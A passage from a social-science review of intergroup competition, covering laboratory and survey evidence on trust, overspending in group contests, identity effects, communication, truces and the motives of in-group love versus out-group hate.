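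That is about as large as the difference in trust between college and high school graduates. It seems too large to be explained by competition at work alone, since many of the people surveyed did not work for firms that faced new rivals. The reforms also raised incomes, but Francois and colleagues argue that higher incomes cannot explain the result, because trust did not increase when oil prices raised incomes in oil-rich states.

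The German Socio-Economic Panel asked the same people about trust in 2003, 2008 and 2013, which gave 9,103 comparisons over five-year periods. In about a quarter of these, the person had changed industry. The measure of competition here runs from 0, when one firm has all the sales, to nearly 1, when many small firms share them. It would be 0.5 for two equal firms and 0.9 for ten. People who moved to an industry that scored 0.1 higher became about 4.5 percentage points more likely to trust others, while those who moved the other way became less trusting. Average trust hardly changed among people who stayed in the same industry. Those who moved to more competitive industries had not been growing more trusting before they moved, and their incomes did not rise faster.

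This evidence comes closest to showing that newcomers adopt local norms, which the theory requires for groups to stay distinct. But people choose their jobs, and a new industry differs from the old one in more than its competitiveness.

### A contest that both sides can win

In the laboratory, the researchers could assign competition at random. They ran 11 sessions in Paris with 20 people each. Participants played in pairs, with a new partner every round, for up to 19 rounds. They received 10 euros each round and could contribute to a common pool. The pool grew by half and was split equally between the two, so each euro returned only 75 cents to the person who gave it. In five of the sessions, a pair received its pool only if it had contributed at least as much as a rival pair.

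| | No rival pair | Rival pair |
|---|---|---|
| Typical contribution, first round | about 2 euros | just under 5 euros |
| Typical contribution, later rounds | falls below 1 euro | mostly above 6 euros |
| Participants who said people can be trusted | 51% | 67% |

The higher contributions are not overspending. A self-interested player gives nothing without a rival, but when there is one, any level of contribution is an equilibrium if all four people choose it. When everyone gives all 10 euros, each ends up with 15, whereas someone who gave nothing would lose the pool and keep only 10. Both pairs were paid when they tied, so both could gain from high effort, unlike groups in the lottery contest.

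Trust rose as much after a generous contribution by a rival as after one by a partner, even though the rival's contribution threatened the participant's payoff. Participants seem to have been learning from both what people in general are like. If competition had made them hostile to the other side, a rival's effort should have made them less trusting.

None of the four tests measured selection directly. No pair in the laboratory went bankrupt or copied a more successful pair, and the surveys do not record which firms had cooperative norms or which survived. Competition may instead raise trust because people respond to incentives and then generalize from what they see. Handley and Mathew nevertheless called the research on firms the most direct support for cultural group selection up to 2020.

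Other experiments suggest that the kind of competition matters. *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, from 2014, describes a game in which one player entrusts money to another, who decides how much to return. Players returned about 40 percent without competition, 30 percent when they competed within their group and 37 percent when groups competed with each other. The phases came in the same order for everyone, so practice may account for part of the difference. A firm that makes its employees compete for bonuses could lose some of the trust that competition with other firms builds. A 2026 paper, *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange*, reviews research on markets and finds that competition tends to reward honest sellers when buyers can learn how each one has behaved, but that market incentives can also weaken people's moral restraint.

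### What competition between firms rewards

"Pro-social behavior from employees makes them more productive, which is good for business," Francois said in a university press release, *Outside competition breeds more trust among coworkers* (2018). He expected firms that get such behavior to outcompete those that don't. But anything that raises a firm's profit can give it this advantage. Colleagues who trust one another can build a better product or keep quiet about a plan to sabotage a competitor.

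Harming a competitor is more profitable when there are fewer of them. If a used-car dealer ruins one of a thousand others, the customers scatter among all the remaining dealers, so the attacker takes all the risk and gets almost none of the benefit. If there are only two firms, the survivor gets all the customers. Hostility should therefore be most profitable in concentrated industries, including those with a few dominant AI companies. Francois and colleagues, however, found the most trust where sales were spread among many firms. Their results show that loyalty inside a firm can grow without hostility toward rivals in that kind of industry, but they provide little evidence about competition between two dominant firms. A question about trusting people in general also would not measure how employees treat a particular rival.

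Peace between firms can be harmful too. If two firms secretly agree to stop competing on price, they reach the best joint outcome for themselves, but their customers pay higher prices. In the basic contest model, nobody outside the two groups is affected, so low effort is a gain for everyone. In a market, some of the effort the firms save would have gone into lower prices or better goods.

### Bankruptcy, copying and killing

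Selection works faster when groups compete more often. Suppose groups with a cooperative norm gain 5 percent on the others in each round of competition. The norm then takes about 90 rounds to spread from a tenth of all groups to nine tenths. That is about 2,250 years if groups compete once per 25-year generation, but 90 years if they compete every year. Francois and colleagues draw a similar contrast between firms and the peoples of Papua New Guinea. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used the rate at which groups in Papua New Guinea had died out to estimate that selection there would take centuries.

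Copying can be even faster, because no group has to fail before its norms change. The German workers changed their answers within five years of an earlier interview, and the participants in Paris within a single session. Both changes happened too fast for unsuccessful groups to have been replaced, so most of the change must have come from individuals learning or responding to incentives. In Choi and Bowles's simulations, which relied on genes and conquest, populations could take thousands of years to switch from peace to war.

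A failed firm's employees also survive to work elsewhere, whereas conquest kills many of the losers. Bankruptcy still wastes equipment and skills that are useful only in the old firm. Employees may also take the old firm's norms with them, which weakens selection unless they adapt to their new workplace, as the German movers seem to have done.

Effort is a separate source of waste, and it can be large even when nobody dies. In the two-group example, the poorer group merely copied the richer one and there were no deaths, but effort under the resulting norm used up the entire prize. Firms often waste less because their effort produces something customers want. But an advertising campaign that only moves customers from one brand to another is more like a cattle raid, which only transfers cattle from the losers to the winners.

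## How much groups spend in laboratory contests, and the effect of group identity

Observers can see who won a raid or a market competition, but winning depends on ability and luck as well as effort. Sheremeta points out that this makes effort hard to measure outside a laboratory. In an experiment, researchers set the prize, record what each person spends, and can calculate exactly how much a self-interested person would spend.

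### The standard experiment

Chowdhury, Jeon and Ramalingam (2016), in *Identity and Group Conflict*, ran a typical contest experiment with students at the University of East Anglia. Two teams of three competed, with the same six people playing all 20 rounds. In each round, every person received 60 tokens and privately decided how many to put into the team's account. A lottery contest decided the winner, and each member of the winning team received 40 tokens. Participants saw both teams' totals but not what each teammate gave. They earned about £16 for an hour.

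Self-interest predicts a team total of 10 tokens. Teams that knew nothing about each other averaged 34.9.

In *In‐Group Versus Out‐Group Preferences in Intergroup Conflict*, Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Sheremeta (2025) kept each team together but gave it a new rival every round, which makes it harder for two teams to settle into a truce or a feud. The prize and team size were the same as in the running example, so predicted spending was 5 per member, but members spent about 15 each.

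### How large the excess is

In almost every group contest in Sheremeta's review, groups spent more than predicted, in some cases up to five times as much. The 2025 paper lists six experiments in which teams spent more than twice the prediction. Individuals competing alone also overspend, but by less. Sheremeta found a median excess of 72 percent across 30 such experiments.

*Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2010) compared lone contestants with teams of four in the game described earlier, where each side is predicted to spend 250 points. Individuals spent more than that, and teams spent much more than individuals. In this experiment and a similar one by Ahn and colleagues, team spending was as much as five times the prediction, or 1,250 points.

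The excess looks different when measured per person.

| Experiment | Self-interested effort per member | Self-interested effort of a lone fighter | Actual effort per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbink and colleagues, teams of four | 62.5 | 250 | up to about 310 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues (2016), teams of three | 3.3 | 10 | 11.6 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), teams of three | 5 | 15 | 14.9 |

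In all three experiments, team members spent roughly what a self-interested person would spend if they were fighting alone for the same individual prize. In theory, teammates should cut back because of one another's efforts, but they mostly didn't. Members would spend this amount if they valued their teammates' payoffs as much as their own, because it is also the best level for each group, but they would also spend it if they ignored the fact that they had teammates.

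### What punishment adds

Abbink and colleagues also let some participants punish their teammates. In theory, this should not change behavior. Punishing costs the punisher and brings no benefit in the last round, so a self-interested person would not punish then. Everybody can foresee this, so the threat of punishment should have no effect in earlier rounds either.

The chance to punish raised spending further, to as much as nine times the predicted amount. At that level, the two teams together spend 4,500 points on a prize worth 4,000. Each member spends about 560 points for an even chance of winning 1,000, and so loses about 60 on average, before the cost of punishing.

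Punishment can still help a team against rivals who lack it. Sheremeta reports that Sääksvuori and colleagues found that groups able to punish did better than groups that weren't. Suppose only one of two four-person teams can punish, and that team spends 2,250 while the other spends 1,250. Members of the team that can punish expect a payoff of about 80 each, and their rivals expect about 45. If both teams spent 1,250, everyone would expect about 190. As with the harsh norms in the previous section, punishment can put a team ahead of its rivals while making its own members poorer.

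### Too large for selection in small populations

Konrad and Morath's mechanism predicts much less overspending than laboratory experiments find. For two teams of three, it raises effort by 20 percent, but participants in the 2025 experiment overspent by about 200 percent. For two teams of four, the predicted increase is 14 percent, while overspending in the laboratory reached as much as 400 percent.

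The theory also wrongly predicts that the excess is largest when two people fight alone and shrinks as more people take part. Its prediction of 100 percent for two lone fighters is close to the median that Sheremeta found. But teams overspend by a larger percentage than individuals, and the excess in contests between individuals grows with the number of contestants. Modak Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, report the second finding from earlier analyses of the same 30 experiments. Selection may still have given people a taste for winning, but this mechanism would not make it strong enough to explain how much they spend in teams.

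### Loyalty, winning and mistakes

If loyalty or spite caused the overspending, the overspending should disappear when there is nobody to help or harm. The 2025 experiment tested this by replacing some players with recorded decisions from people who had already been paid, so nothing that happened later could affect them.

| Teammates | Rivals | Average effort |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Live | 14.9 |
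| Live | Recorded | 14.4 |
| Recorded | Recorded | 14.8 |

The differences were not statistically significant. People who played alone with recordings spent as much as people in real teams, although their effort benefited neither them nor anyone else. If everyone else spends 15, a person can expect a payoff of 15 from spending 15 and 24 from spending nothing.

This is the best evidence that people can overspend heavily without loyalty or spite, but it does not show that the two never matter. Participants who faced only recordings spent 5 or less in 33 percent of their decisions, compared with 22 percent in the fully live contest, so some may have held back when no teammate was relying on them. The researchers also suspect that recordings do not remove all social feeling. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2012) measured participants' concern for others separately from their effort in a conflict.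 They concluded that parochial altruism was the motive and said they had ruled out competing explanations. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with people spending just as much when they had no live teammates or rivals.

People may enjoy winning, perhaps even against a recording. Sheremeta's research found that this explains part of the overspending in contests between individuals. His review also describes experiments in which people contributed more to their group just because they learned how it ranked against another, with no prize at stake between the groups. But the enjoyment would have to be very strong to explain all the overspending. To raise effort from 5 to 15, winning would have to be worth 120 to each person on top of the prize of 60.

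Mistakes probably account for some of the rest. In the 2025 experiment, average effort fell from around 20 to between 10 and 15 over 20 rounds, which suggests that people were learning. Earlier studies found that people who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers spent less in one-shot contests. Mistakes are also more likely to raise spending than lower it, because people can spend anything from 0 to 60 and the self-interested amount is 5. Someone who chose at random would spend 30 on average. Even after 20 rounds, though, effort was at least twice the predicted level.

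Imitation can keep spending high once it has started high, but it doesn't explain how spending became so high. In the East Anglia experiment, people spent more after rounds in which the rival team had spent more. At these levels, a self-interested team would spend less as its rivals spent more. If its rivals spend 35, it does best by spending only about 2.5 in total, and if they spend 46, it should spend nothing.

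How much a concern for relative payoff raises spending depends on whom people compare themselves with. In the running example, a person who wants to beat the average payoff of all five others spends 6. Someone who wants only to beat the average of the three rivals spends 10, and someone who wants only to beat the average of the two teammates spends nothing. None of these comparisons produces an effort of 15, though comparison with rivals could account for half of the excess.

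### What a meaningless label does

In the experiments described so far, only the contest set the two teams apart. Real rivals usually also differ in nationality, religion or some other identity, and psychologists have long studied how small a difference is enough to make people favor their own group.

According to *Social Identity, Group Behavior, and Teams* (Charness and Chen, 2020), the psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to understand how ordinary Germans could have behaved as they did under the Nazis. In 1971 Tajfel and colleagues published what is considered the first experiment with "minimal groups", which are as meaningless as researchers can make them. Participants join a group on some trivial basis, such as which of two painters they prefer. They never interact, and they know only which group each of the others belongs to. They then divide points between other people, with no effect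 on their own earnings. Participants usually give more to members of their own group.

The last condition matters because people who fight for their group give something up. Chen and Li's *Group Identity and Social Preferences* (2009) extended the method to decisions that affected participants' own earnings. Some participants were grouped by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and others by the color of a slip they drew. In most sessions, group members could then chat online to solve a problem together. Finally, participants played two-person games, chosen from a set of 24, with members of their own group or the other.

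When paired with a member of their own group, participants showed 47 percent more concern for the other player's payoff if they were ahead and 93 percent less envy if they were behind. They were also 19 percent more likely to reward that player's good behavior and 13 percent less likely to punish bad behavior.

These results show favoritism, but not general hostility toward the other group. The 47 percent figure is relative to people's concern for outsiders, which was itself positive. In a contest, goodwill toward rivals reduces effort and can cancel out the effect of favoritism toward teammates. Suppose people in the running example give each rival's payoff a weight of 0.2 and each teammate's a weight 47 percent higher, about 0.29. They would spend 4.9 each, slightly less than purely selfish people would.

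Favoritism in minimal groups may also depend on what people expect in return. Chen and Li describe an experiment by Yamagishi and Kiyonari in which people cooperated more with members of their own group when both players chose simultaneously. The difference disappeared when participants moved first and expected the other player to respond to their choice. If so, a group label matters because people expect favors from others who share it, and an anonymous teammate in a contest has little opportunity to return a favor.

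### Colors, painters and race

The economist Amartya Sen argued that making people aware of a real identity can escalate conflict, while a classification such as shoe size does not. The East Anglia experiment tested this. In every contest, three white students competed against three East Asian students. Some participants knew nothing about the composition of the teams, some learned only that one team was "green" and the other "blue", and some learned that the teams differed by race.

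| What participants knew | Effort per team | Multiple of prediction | Share of the prize used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested prediction | 10 | 1 | 17% |
| Nothing | 34.9 | 3.5 | 58% |
| Colors | 38.0 | 3.8 | 63% |
| Race | 46.0 | 4.6 | 77% |

Revealing race raised spending by 32 percent, partly because fewer people contributed nothing. Participants contributed nothing in 24 percent of decisions when they had no information and in 17 percent when they knew the teams' race. The color labels had no statistically significant effect.

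The evidence for the effect of race is not strong. Each version had 72 participants but only 12 separate contests, and a difference in team spending at least this large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time if race made no difference. White and East Asian participants responded similarly, but almost all of the increase came from women, whose average effort rose from 11.7 to 18.3, while men's rose from 11.5 to 12.4. The researchers had no hypothesis about gender, so this difference between women and men needs to be tested again with new participants.

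If the averages are taken at face value, identity adds less to spending than the contest itself does. Teams that knew nothing about each other already spent 25 tokens more than self-interest predicts, and knowing the other team's race added another 11. Loyalty alone is unlikely to explain the total of 46, because members who valued each teammate's payoff as highly as their own would spend only 30 per team. The rest would have to come from hostility, enjoyment of winning or error, and the experiment cannot separate these.

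The 2025 experiment also tested minimal labels by telling half of its participants that their teammates all preferred the same painter, Klee or Kandinsky, and that the rival team preferred the other. Average effort was about 0.7 higher with the labels in all three versions of the contest, but none of the differences was statistically significant. If such trivial labels do increase spending, the effect is probably small compared with the excess of 10 found without them.

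Other real identities have not consistently increased spending. Bhaumik, Chowdhury and colleagues, in *Identity, Communication, and Conflict*, found no overall increase when two individuals competing against each other learned about each other's immigrant background. The 2025 paper also cites work by Huang and colleagues in which political partisanship did not affect how hard people competed. The identities and the experiments differ in many ways, so it is not clear why only race seemed to matter. People may also differ in how readily they respond to any identity. Kranton and colleagues distinguish "groupy" people, who treat others differently depending on their group, from people whose behavior hardly changes.

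### Choosing and working with teammates

Sheremeta cites an experiment by Herbst and colleagues in which spending rose further when participants could choose their own groups. Members may have felt more loyal to groups they had chosen, or people who like to compete may tend to join one another.

Working together also seems to increase cooperation more than sharing a label does. Chen and Li describe an experiment by Eckel and Grossman in which merely belonging to a named team did not overcome self-interest in a game about contributing to a common good, but teams that had first solved problems together cooperated more. Charness and Chen report that solving anagrams as a group greatly increased participants' later contributions in another game. When people could choose new partners, however, those with more money tended to choose one another over the friends they had worked with.

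Shared work can strengthen favoritism too. Jiang and Li randomly assigned people to groups, had each group solve puzzles together, and then paired participants as employer and worker. The employer decided how much of the revenue to offer but could not observe the worker's effort. Employers offered more to workers from their own group, and those workers' effort responded more strongly to the offers. The experiment shows that working together can build trust within a group, but because participants weren't competing against another group, it doesn't show how much more they would spend to defeat one.

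## Talking within a group and talking with the rival group

The effect of talking in a contest depends on who takes part. In the running example, if each group talks privately and agrees on the effort that is best for itself, each person's spending rises from 5 to 15. Neither group's chance of winning changes, so each person's expected payoff falls from 25 to 15. If all six people talk and agree to spend nothing, each person's expected payoff is 30.

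Sutter and Strassmair (2007), in *Communication, cooperation and collusion in team tournaments*, use an argument by the social theorist Jon Elster to explain why talk could have such different effects. People in a discussion can hardly defend a proposal by saying that it is good for themselves, so they look for one that is good for everyone present. Teammates who talk alone will then settle on what is best for the team, at the rivals' expense, but if the rivals join the conversation, the participants will also take the rivals' losses into account.

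### Talk inside each group

Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2012) tested both kinds of talk in *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games*, using a contest where a group's effort equals the lowest effort of any member. Teams face this rule when each member has a separate task and one bad performance ruins the result. As in the running example, each group had three members and each winner received 60.

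Under this weakest-link rule, a member who spends more than their teammates wastes the excess, and one who spends less weakens the whole group. If everyone in both groups spends the same amount, up to 15, nobody can gain by changing only their own effort. The benchmark for self-interested players therefore ranges from 0, which is peace, to 15, the group's best level. Members have no incentive to free-ride, but they need to know what their teammates will spend in order to match it.

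Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2015), in *Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games*, added contests in which only one of the two groups could talk. Each version had eight pairs of groups. The six people in each pair stayed together for 30 rounds, and groups with a chat window could use it for a minute before each round.

| Who could talk | Average effort | Average of the group's lowest effort | Expected payoff |
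|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.2 | 8.3 | 18.8 |
| Both groups, each in private | 20.1 | 18.9 | 9.9 |
| One group only: the group with the chat | 14.0 | 13.6 | 22.7 |
| One group only: the group without it | 11.3 | 8.9 | 12.0 |

When the members of each group could talk privately among themselves, spending rose by 80 percent and expected payoffs fell by nearly half. Members wasted less effort because they matched one another's effort more closely, but at a much higher level.

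Better coordination explains only part of the increase in effort. Against rivals whose lowest effort is 8.9, a group does best at about 14 per member, which is almost exactly what groups put in when they could talk and their rivals could not. Against rivals whose lowest effort is 18.9, the best effort is about 15, but when both groups could talk they put in 20, more than was best for their own group.

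The content of the messages may explain this. In the contests where both groups could talk, members reached an agreement in 82 percent of the chats. They urged one another to raise effort to win in 33 percent, and to hold back in 23 percent. Over the last 20 rounds, effort was about 6 higher when members had urged one another to compete and about 11 lower when they had proposed holding back. People who already wanted to fight may have written the aggressive messages, so these figures don't show how much the messages themselves changed effort. Effort was also higher when there was bullying, but bullying appeared in only 3 percent of chats. Shame may matter more in contests where members' efforts add up and a member can gain by shirking.

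### Choosing to talk

When only one group could chat privately, it won about 61 percent of the time. Its expected payoff was 22.7, compared with 18.8 when nobody could talk, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The clearest effect was on the silent group, whose payoff fell by more than a third, a drop unlikely to be due to chance.

Cason and colleagues then let groups choose whether to talk. Another 72 people played ten rounds in silence, and each group then voted on whether to open its own chat for the next ten rounds, which required a unanimous vote. In the first vote, 65 of the 72 people voted to talk, and 17 of the 24 groups opened their chat. The groups voted again before the last ten rounds. This time 68 people voted to talk and 20 groups opened their chat, so every pair had at least one group that could talk. Where both groups had chosen to talk, members spent 21 on average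 and expected a payoff of 8.9.

Cason and colleagues compare the choice to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by talking whatever the other does, but both do worse when both talk than when neither does. In their theory, a group never loses by opening its chat. The payoffs only partly fit this account. Against a rival group that talked, silent groups earned 12.0 and talking groups 9.9. The gap could be due to chance, but it appeared again among the groups that voted, at 11.7 and 8.9. Groups therefore had little financial reason to talk when their rival did.

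Members may have had other reasons to vote for chat. Chatting was free and probably more pleasant than silence, and some members plainly cared about winning. One wrote, "we might earn 10 francs less, but we can increase chances of winning". Others may have wanted to avoid falling behind the other group. A group also couldn't offer to stay silent if its rivals did the same, because the ballot covered only its own chat. So although the votes show that people want to talk to their teammates, they might still accept an agreement under which both groups gave it up.

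### Talk across the groups

*Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games* reports that talk between the rival groups had the opposite effect in the 2012 experiment, making competition less destructive and raising payoffs.

The same contrast appeared in a contest without the weakest-link rule. In *Communication in intergroup conflicts*, Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori (2012) had groups compete repeatedly for a prize that every member of the winning group enjoyed. Groups spent significantly more when members could talk only among themselves than when nobody could talk. An earlier version of the study, *More than Words* (Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori, 2010), reports that groups spent significantly less when they could talk both among themselves and with their rivals than when nobody could talk. Talk within a group therefore need not escalate the contest if the group can also talk with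 its rivals.

The groups in this experiment avoided conflict by taking turns winning. In the running example, one group could spend a token amount while the other spent nothing, and then swap roles in the next round. Each member would then receive 60 every second round at almost no cost. If nobody ever spent anything, members would also average about 30 a round, but one group could lose several times in a row and begin to doubt the arrangement.

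Sutter and Strassmair compared more kinds of conversation in a tournament. Two teams of three chose efforts between 0 and 100 for ten rounds. Each team earned money from its output, and the team with the lower output paid 90 to the other. Because effort was productive, the best level for all six people was 75 instead of zero.

| Who could talk | Average effort | Best effort for those talking |
|---|---|---|
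| Nobody | 58 | 62.5 (self-interested) |
| Three pairs, each with one member from each team | 60 | 25 |
| All six, with every message public | 76 | 75 |
| All six, with a choice of private or public messages | 81 | 75 to 100 |
| Each team in private | 89 | 100 |

Apart from the pairs, the averages fit Elster's argument well, but the individual choices fit it less well. When every message was public, only 8 percent of choices were close to 75. The most common choice was 100, which is best for one team but bad for the two together. Many truces had failed or had never been made.

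Teams that could choose their channel used the private one in every round and the public one in only 46 percent of rounds, often just to say hello. In 8 percent of their chats, members suggested lying to the other team, and these suggestions were associated with higher effort. A channel between rivals can thus be used to deceive as well as to make peace. Private talk did less damage here than in a lottery contest, since some of the extra effort was productive. Teams that could talk internally earned more on average than those that couldn't.

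### Why truces last or break

No authority enforced these agreements, so a self-interested person would keep one only if breaking it cost more than it gained. Suppose all six people in the running example have agreed to spend nothing. A member who secretly spends 1 ends up with 59 instead of an expected 30, a gain of 29. If the agreement then breaks down and everyone goes back to spending 5, that member loses 5 in every later round, so cheating pays unless at least six more rounds remain. If everyone goes back to spending 15 instead, two more rounds are enough to make cheating unprofitable.

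A truce is easier to keep when the fight that would follow its collapse is fiercer. Talk inside each group makes the fight fiercer, so it might help stabilize a truce once the two groups can negotiate. Under the weakest-link rule for combining effort, a member who breaks the truce alone achieves nothing, because the group's effort stays at zero until all three members spend.

If everyone knows which round is the last, self-interested players should break a truce in that round and, anticipating this, in every earlier one. Threats to punish teammates should fail for the same reason. In practice, people keep their agreements more often than this predicts. In Sutter and Strassmair's experiment, team members broke their internal agreements only about 10 percent of the time, mostly in the final round.

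In *Communication and conflict management*, Eisenkopf (2015) tested how long truces between rivals last after they can no longer communicate. Two individuals, with no teammates to control, competed for 50 rounds and could chat only in rounds 11 to 25. In one setting, each round had its own prize of 1,000 points, and the predicted spending under self-interest was 250 points.

| Average spending, one prize per round | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–25 | Rounds 26–50 |
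|---|---|---|---|
| Never able to talk | 275 | 227 | 198 |
| Able to talk in rounds 11–25 | 260 | 32 | 29 |

Spending collapsed as soon as the contestants could talk and stayed low for 25 rounds after communication ended. Pairs that had competed harder in the first ten rounds spent only slightly more afterward.

Lasting peace was less common when the prize was hard to share. In a second setting, the winner of one randomly chosen round received 50,000 points and the other rounds paid nothing. The average value of a round was the same, but taking turns could no longer give both people equal earnings. Among pairs who could talk and had not already made peace, 70 percent were at peace in the last five rounds with many prizes, compared with 42 percent with only one. Most of this gap arose because fewer pairs made peace in the first place.

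Eisenkopf also tested a weak form of enforcement. In some contests, a third person who lost money when the contestants fought joined the chat, and in some of those, this person could also fine the contestants. Neither arrangement clearly improved on talk alone. But only about a tenth of those who could impose fines ever threatened to, and contestants already settled most conflicts by talking, so the experiment is a poor test of what a determined enforcer could achieve.

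### Who speaks for a group

A truce between groups also depends on whether the people who make it can get their teammates to follow it. In Sutter and Strassmair's tournament, each member of one team could chat with one member of the other team, but not with teammates. These conversations had no effect on effort. Two people who agreed to hold back had no way to get the other four players to do the same, and most messages were complaints about the sender's own teammates.

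In Heine and Riedl (2025), *Let's (Not) Escalate This! Leadership and Communication in a Group Contest*, groups of four competed for 15 rounds for a prize worth 480 to each winner if they shared it equally. Self-interested players would be expected to spend 120 tokens per group, but groups spent almost three times as much on average. In most versions, each group had a randomly chosen leader who spent first, in view of the others. In some versions, the two leaders could chat with each other for 45 seconds before each round.

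When the winners shared the prize equally, spending was lower in contests where leaders could chat than in any other version with leaders, and it fell over time. When the winning leader received the whole prize of 1,920 and decided how to divide it, chatting did not reduce spending, which if anything rose from round to round.

A leader who controls the prize can gain up to four times as much from winning, which may make a truce less attractive. This is probably not the whole explanation, because about 60 percent of the shares leaders gave to followers were close to equal. Leaders also gave more to followers who had spent more, which rewarded the effort that a truce is meant to reduce. Followers in every version tended to spend more when their leader did, which suggests that leaders can lead a group into a truce as well as a fight.

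Even in the successful version, spending was not reliably lower than in contests without leaders, so the leaders' chat may have done little more than undo the escalation that leaders cause. However, with nine pairs of groups per version, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. The journal version, *Let's (not) escalate this! Leadership and communication in a group contest* (Heine and Riedl, 2026), also concludes that leaders do not solve the problem of overspending.

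The content of leaders' messages seems to matter more than their friendliness. In the equal-sharing version, leaders spent about 14 tokens less after messages proposing low contributions, but about 10 more after small talk or attempts to bond. Heine and Riedl treat these results as exploratory, and a leader who already planned to spend heavily might have preferred to chat about something else. Bhaumik and colleagues found a compatible result in contests between British and immigrant participants. Letting people tell a rival about a personal characteristic of their choice did not change the average level of conflict, but it did change how people fought over time.

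Most of these participants had no quarrel before the experiment began. In *Destructive Communication*, Werner and Andres (2024) varied how polarized people were in an online experiment on trust. Once people were polarized enough, talking no longer increased trust, and it made them less trustworthy. Many of them talked about what divided them. They weren't competing for a group prize, so the experiment can't show whether talking would make hostile groups spend more on a contest. But it gives a reason to doubt that old enemies would agree to truces as easily as strangers in a laboratory do.

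## Whether people fight from loyalty, hatred or fear

Whether old enemies can make peace depends partly on why they fight. People who fight to help their teammates lose nothing from a truce that keeps those teammates safe. People who fight because they expect an attack need a reason to believe that none is coming. People who want the other side to suffer have to give up something they want in any peace.

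A person's effort in a contest does not show whether they fight from loyalty, hatred or fear, because each unit of effort both helps their own side and hurts the other. Altruism and spite can lead to the same effort, as the basic model showed, and so can fear of what the rivals will do.

### A harmless way to help

The intergroup prisoner's dilemma, a game from Bornstein's research program, has the same ambiguity. Members of two three-person teams decide whether to contribute, and a contribution benefits their own team but also takes money from the rivals. Self-interested members would contribute nothing, so any contribution is overspending.

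*"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation in intergroup conflict* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) added a pool that helps the group just as much but does not affect the rivals. The table shows the effect of one unit of money in the version used in *Parochial reciprocity* (Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues, 2023).

| Use of one unit | Self | Each of two teammates | Each of three rivals | All six together |
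|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Harmless pool | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Harmful pool | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Compared with keeping the unit, a contributor loses 0.5, and the two teammates gain 1 between them. If only the harmful pool is available, the three rivals also lose 1.5 between them. Someone with altruism a and spite s therefore contributes if

a + 1.5s > 0.5.

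Altruism of just over one half is enough to make someone contribute, and so is spite of just over one third. When both pools are available, they cost the contributor the same, so someone with even slight spite toward the rivals should choose the harmful pool, and someone with even slight goodwill toward them should choose the harmless one.

Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, give the figures from the 2008 experiment. Contributions to the harmful pool were about 30 percent when it was the only option, and about 6 percent when people could choose the harmless pool instead. Most of the harm was apparently a side effect of people helping their own group. Total contributions also rose when the harmless pool was available, which suggests that some people had been holding back to avoid harming the rivals.

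Halevy and colleagues also let some groups talk among themselves beforehand. Those groups gave more to the harmless pool but no more to the harmful one. In the contests described earlier, private talk led to more waste, but group members there could help one another only by fighting.

People may also accept harm to outsiders for the sake of order within their own group. *Intergroup Conflict as a By-Product of Parochial Prosociality* describes experiments in which some people chose a shared good that hurt another group over a harmless one, because the harmless one would have given their own group less or divided the benefits unequally.

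Böhm (2016) argues in *Intuitive Participation in Aggressive Intergroup Conflict* that people who are indifferent to the rivals should give equally to both pools, so people show ill will only if they give more to the harmful one. Böhm was commenting on an experiment in which participants whose self-control had been taxed by a demanding task gave more to the harmful pool than other participants did. They still gave less to it than to the harmless pool, so Böhm concluded that they had become less friendly to the rivals, not hostile.

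### Withholding help from an enemy

The groups in the 2008 experiment had no history, and their members had little reason to dislike each other. Weisel and Böhm repeated the game with 395 fans of four German football clubs, and each fan could win €40 or more. They matched fans with supporters of the same club, of an ordinary competitor or of an arch-rival. A second study used supporters of political parties. In some versions of the game, one pool helped the other group instead of hurting it, so people could show hostility simply by choosing the pool that helped only their own side.

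People were generally reluctant to actively harm another group, even a bitter rival, unless its moral convictions opposed their own. Greater enmity made people less willing to help the other group, but not more willing to hurt it. In *Parochial Cooperation in Nested Intergroup Dilemmas Is Reduced When It Harms Out-Groups*, Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues similarly found that participants preferred helping their own group to helping everyone, but this preference was weaker when helping their own group hurt the other.

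Behavior in Belfast fits this pattern. For *Cooperation and conflict* (2014), Silva and Mace paid Catholic and Protestant residents £5 for answering a survey and then invited them to donate it. The residents did not know that the invitation was part of an experiment. The researchers also left stamped letters addressed to fictional charities on the pavement to see how many people would post them.

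| Recipient | Residents who donated | Letters returned |
|---|---|---|
| Own side | 76% | 63% |
| Neutral charity | 77% | 65% |
| Other side | 52% | 53% |

Residents donated no more to their own side than to a neutral charity, but they donated less to the other side. The predicted chance of donating to the other side's school was 64 percent among people who had experienced the least sectarian threat and 20 percent among those who had experienced the most. Threat had no clear relationship with donations to people's own side.

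Refusing to donate leaves a person £5 richer, so it is not spite. It is not pure selfishness either, since a purely selfish person would refuse to donate to either school.

### Measuring altruism and parochialism separately

Böhm and colleagues asked whether altruism and parochialism are separate traits, as Choi and Bowles's model assumes. Earlier researchers had inferred parochialism by comparing how much people would give up for insiders and for outsiders. A wholly selfish person gives up nothing for either, so they appear unbiased even if they would favor an insider when doing so required no sacrifice.

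The team solved this problem with two sets of six choices. In one set, participants divided money between themselves and another person, which measured altruism. In the other, their own payment stayed the same while they divided money between a member of their own group and an outsider, which measured parochialism. The team used both measures in five studies with 1,121 participants: German students, German football fans, American party supporters, Nyangatom men in Ethiopia and another sample of Americans.

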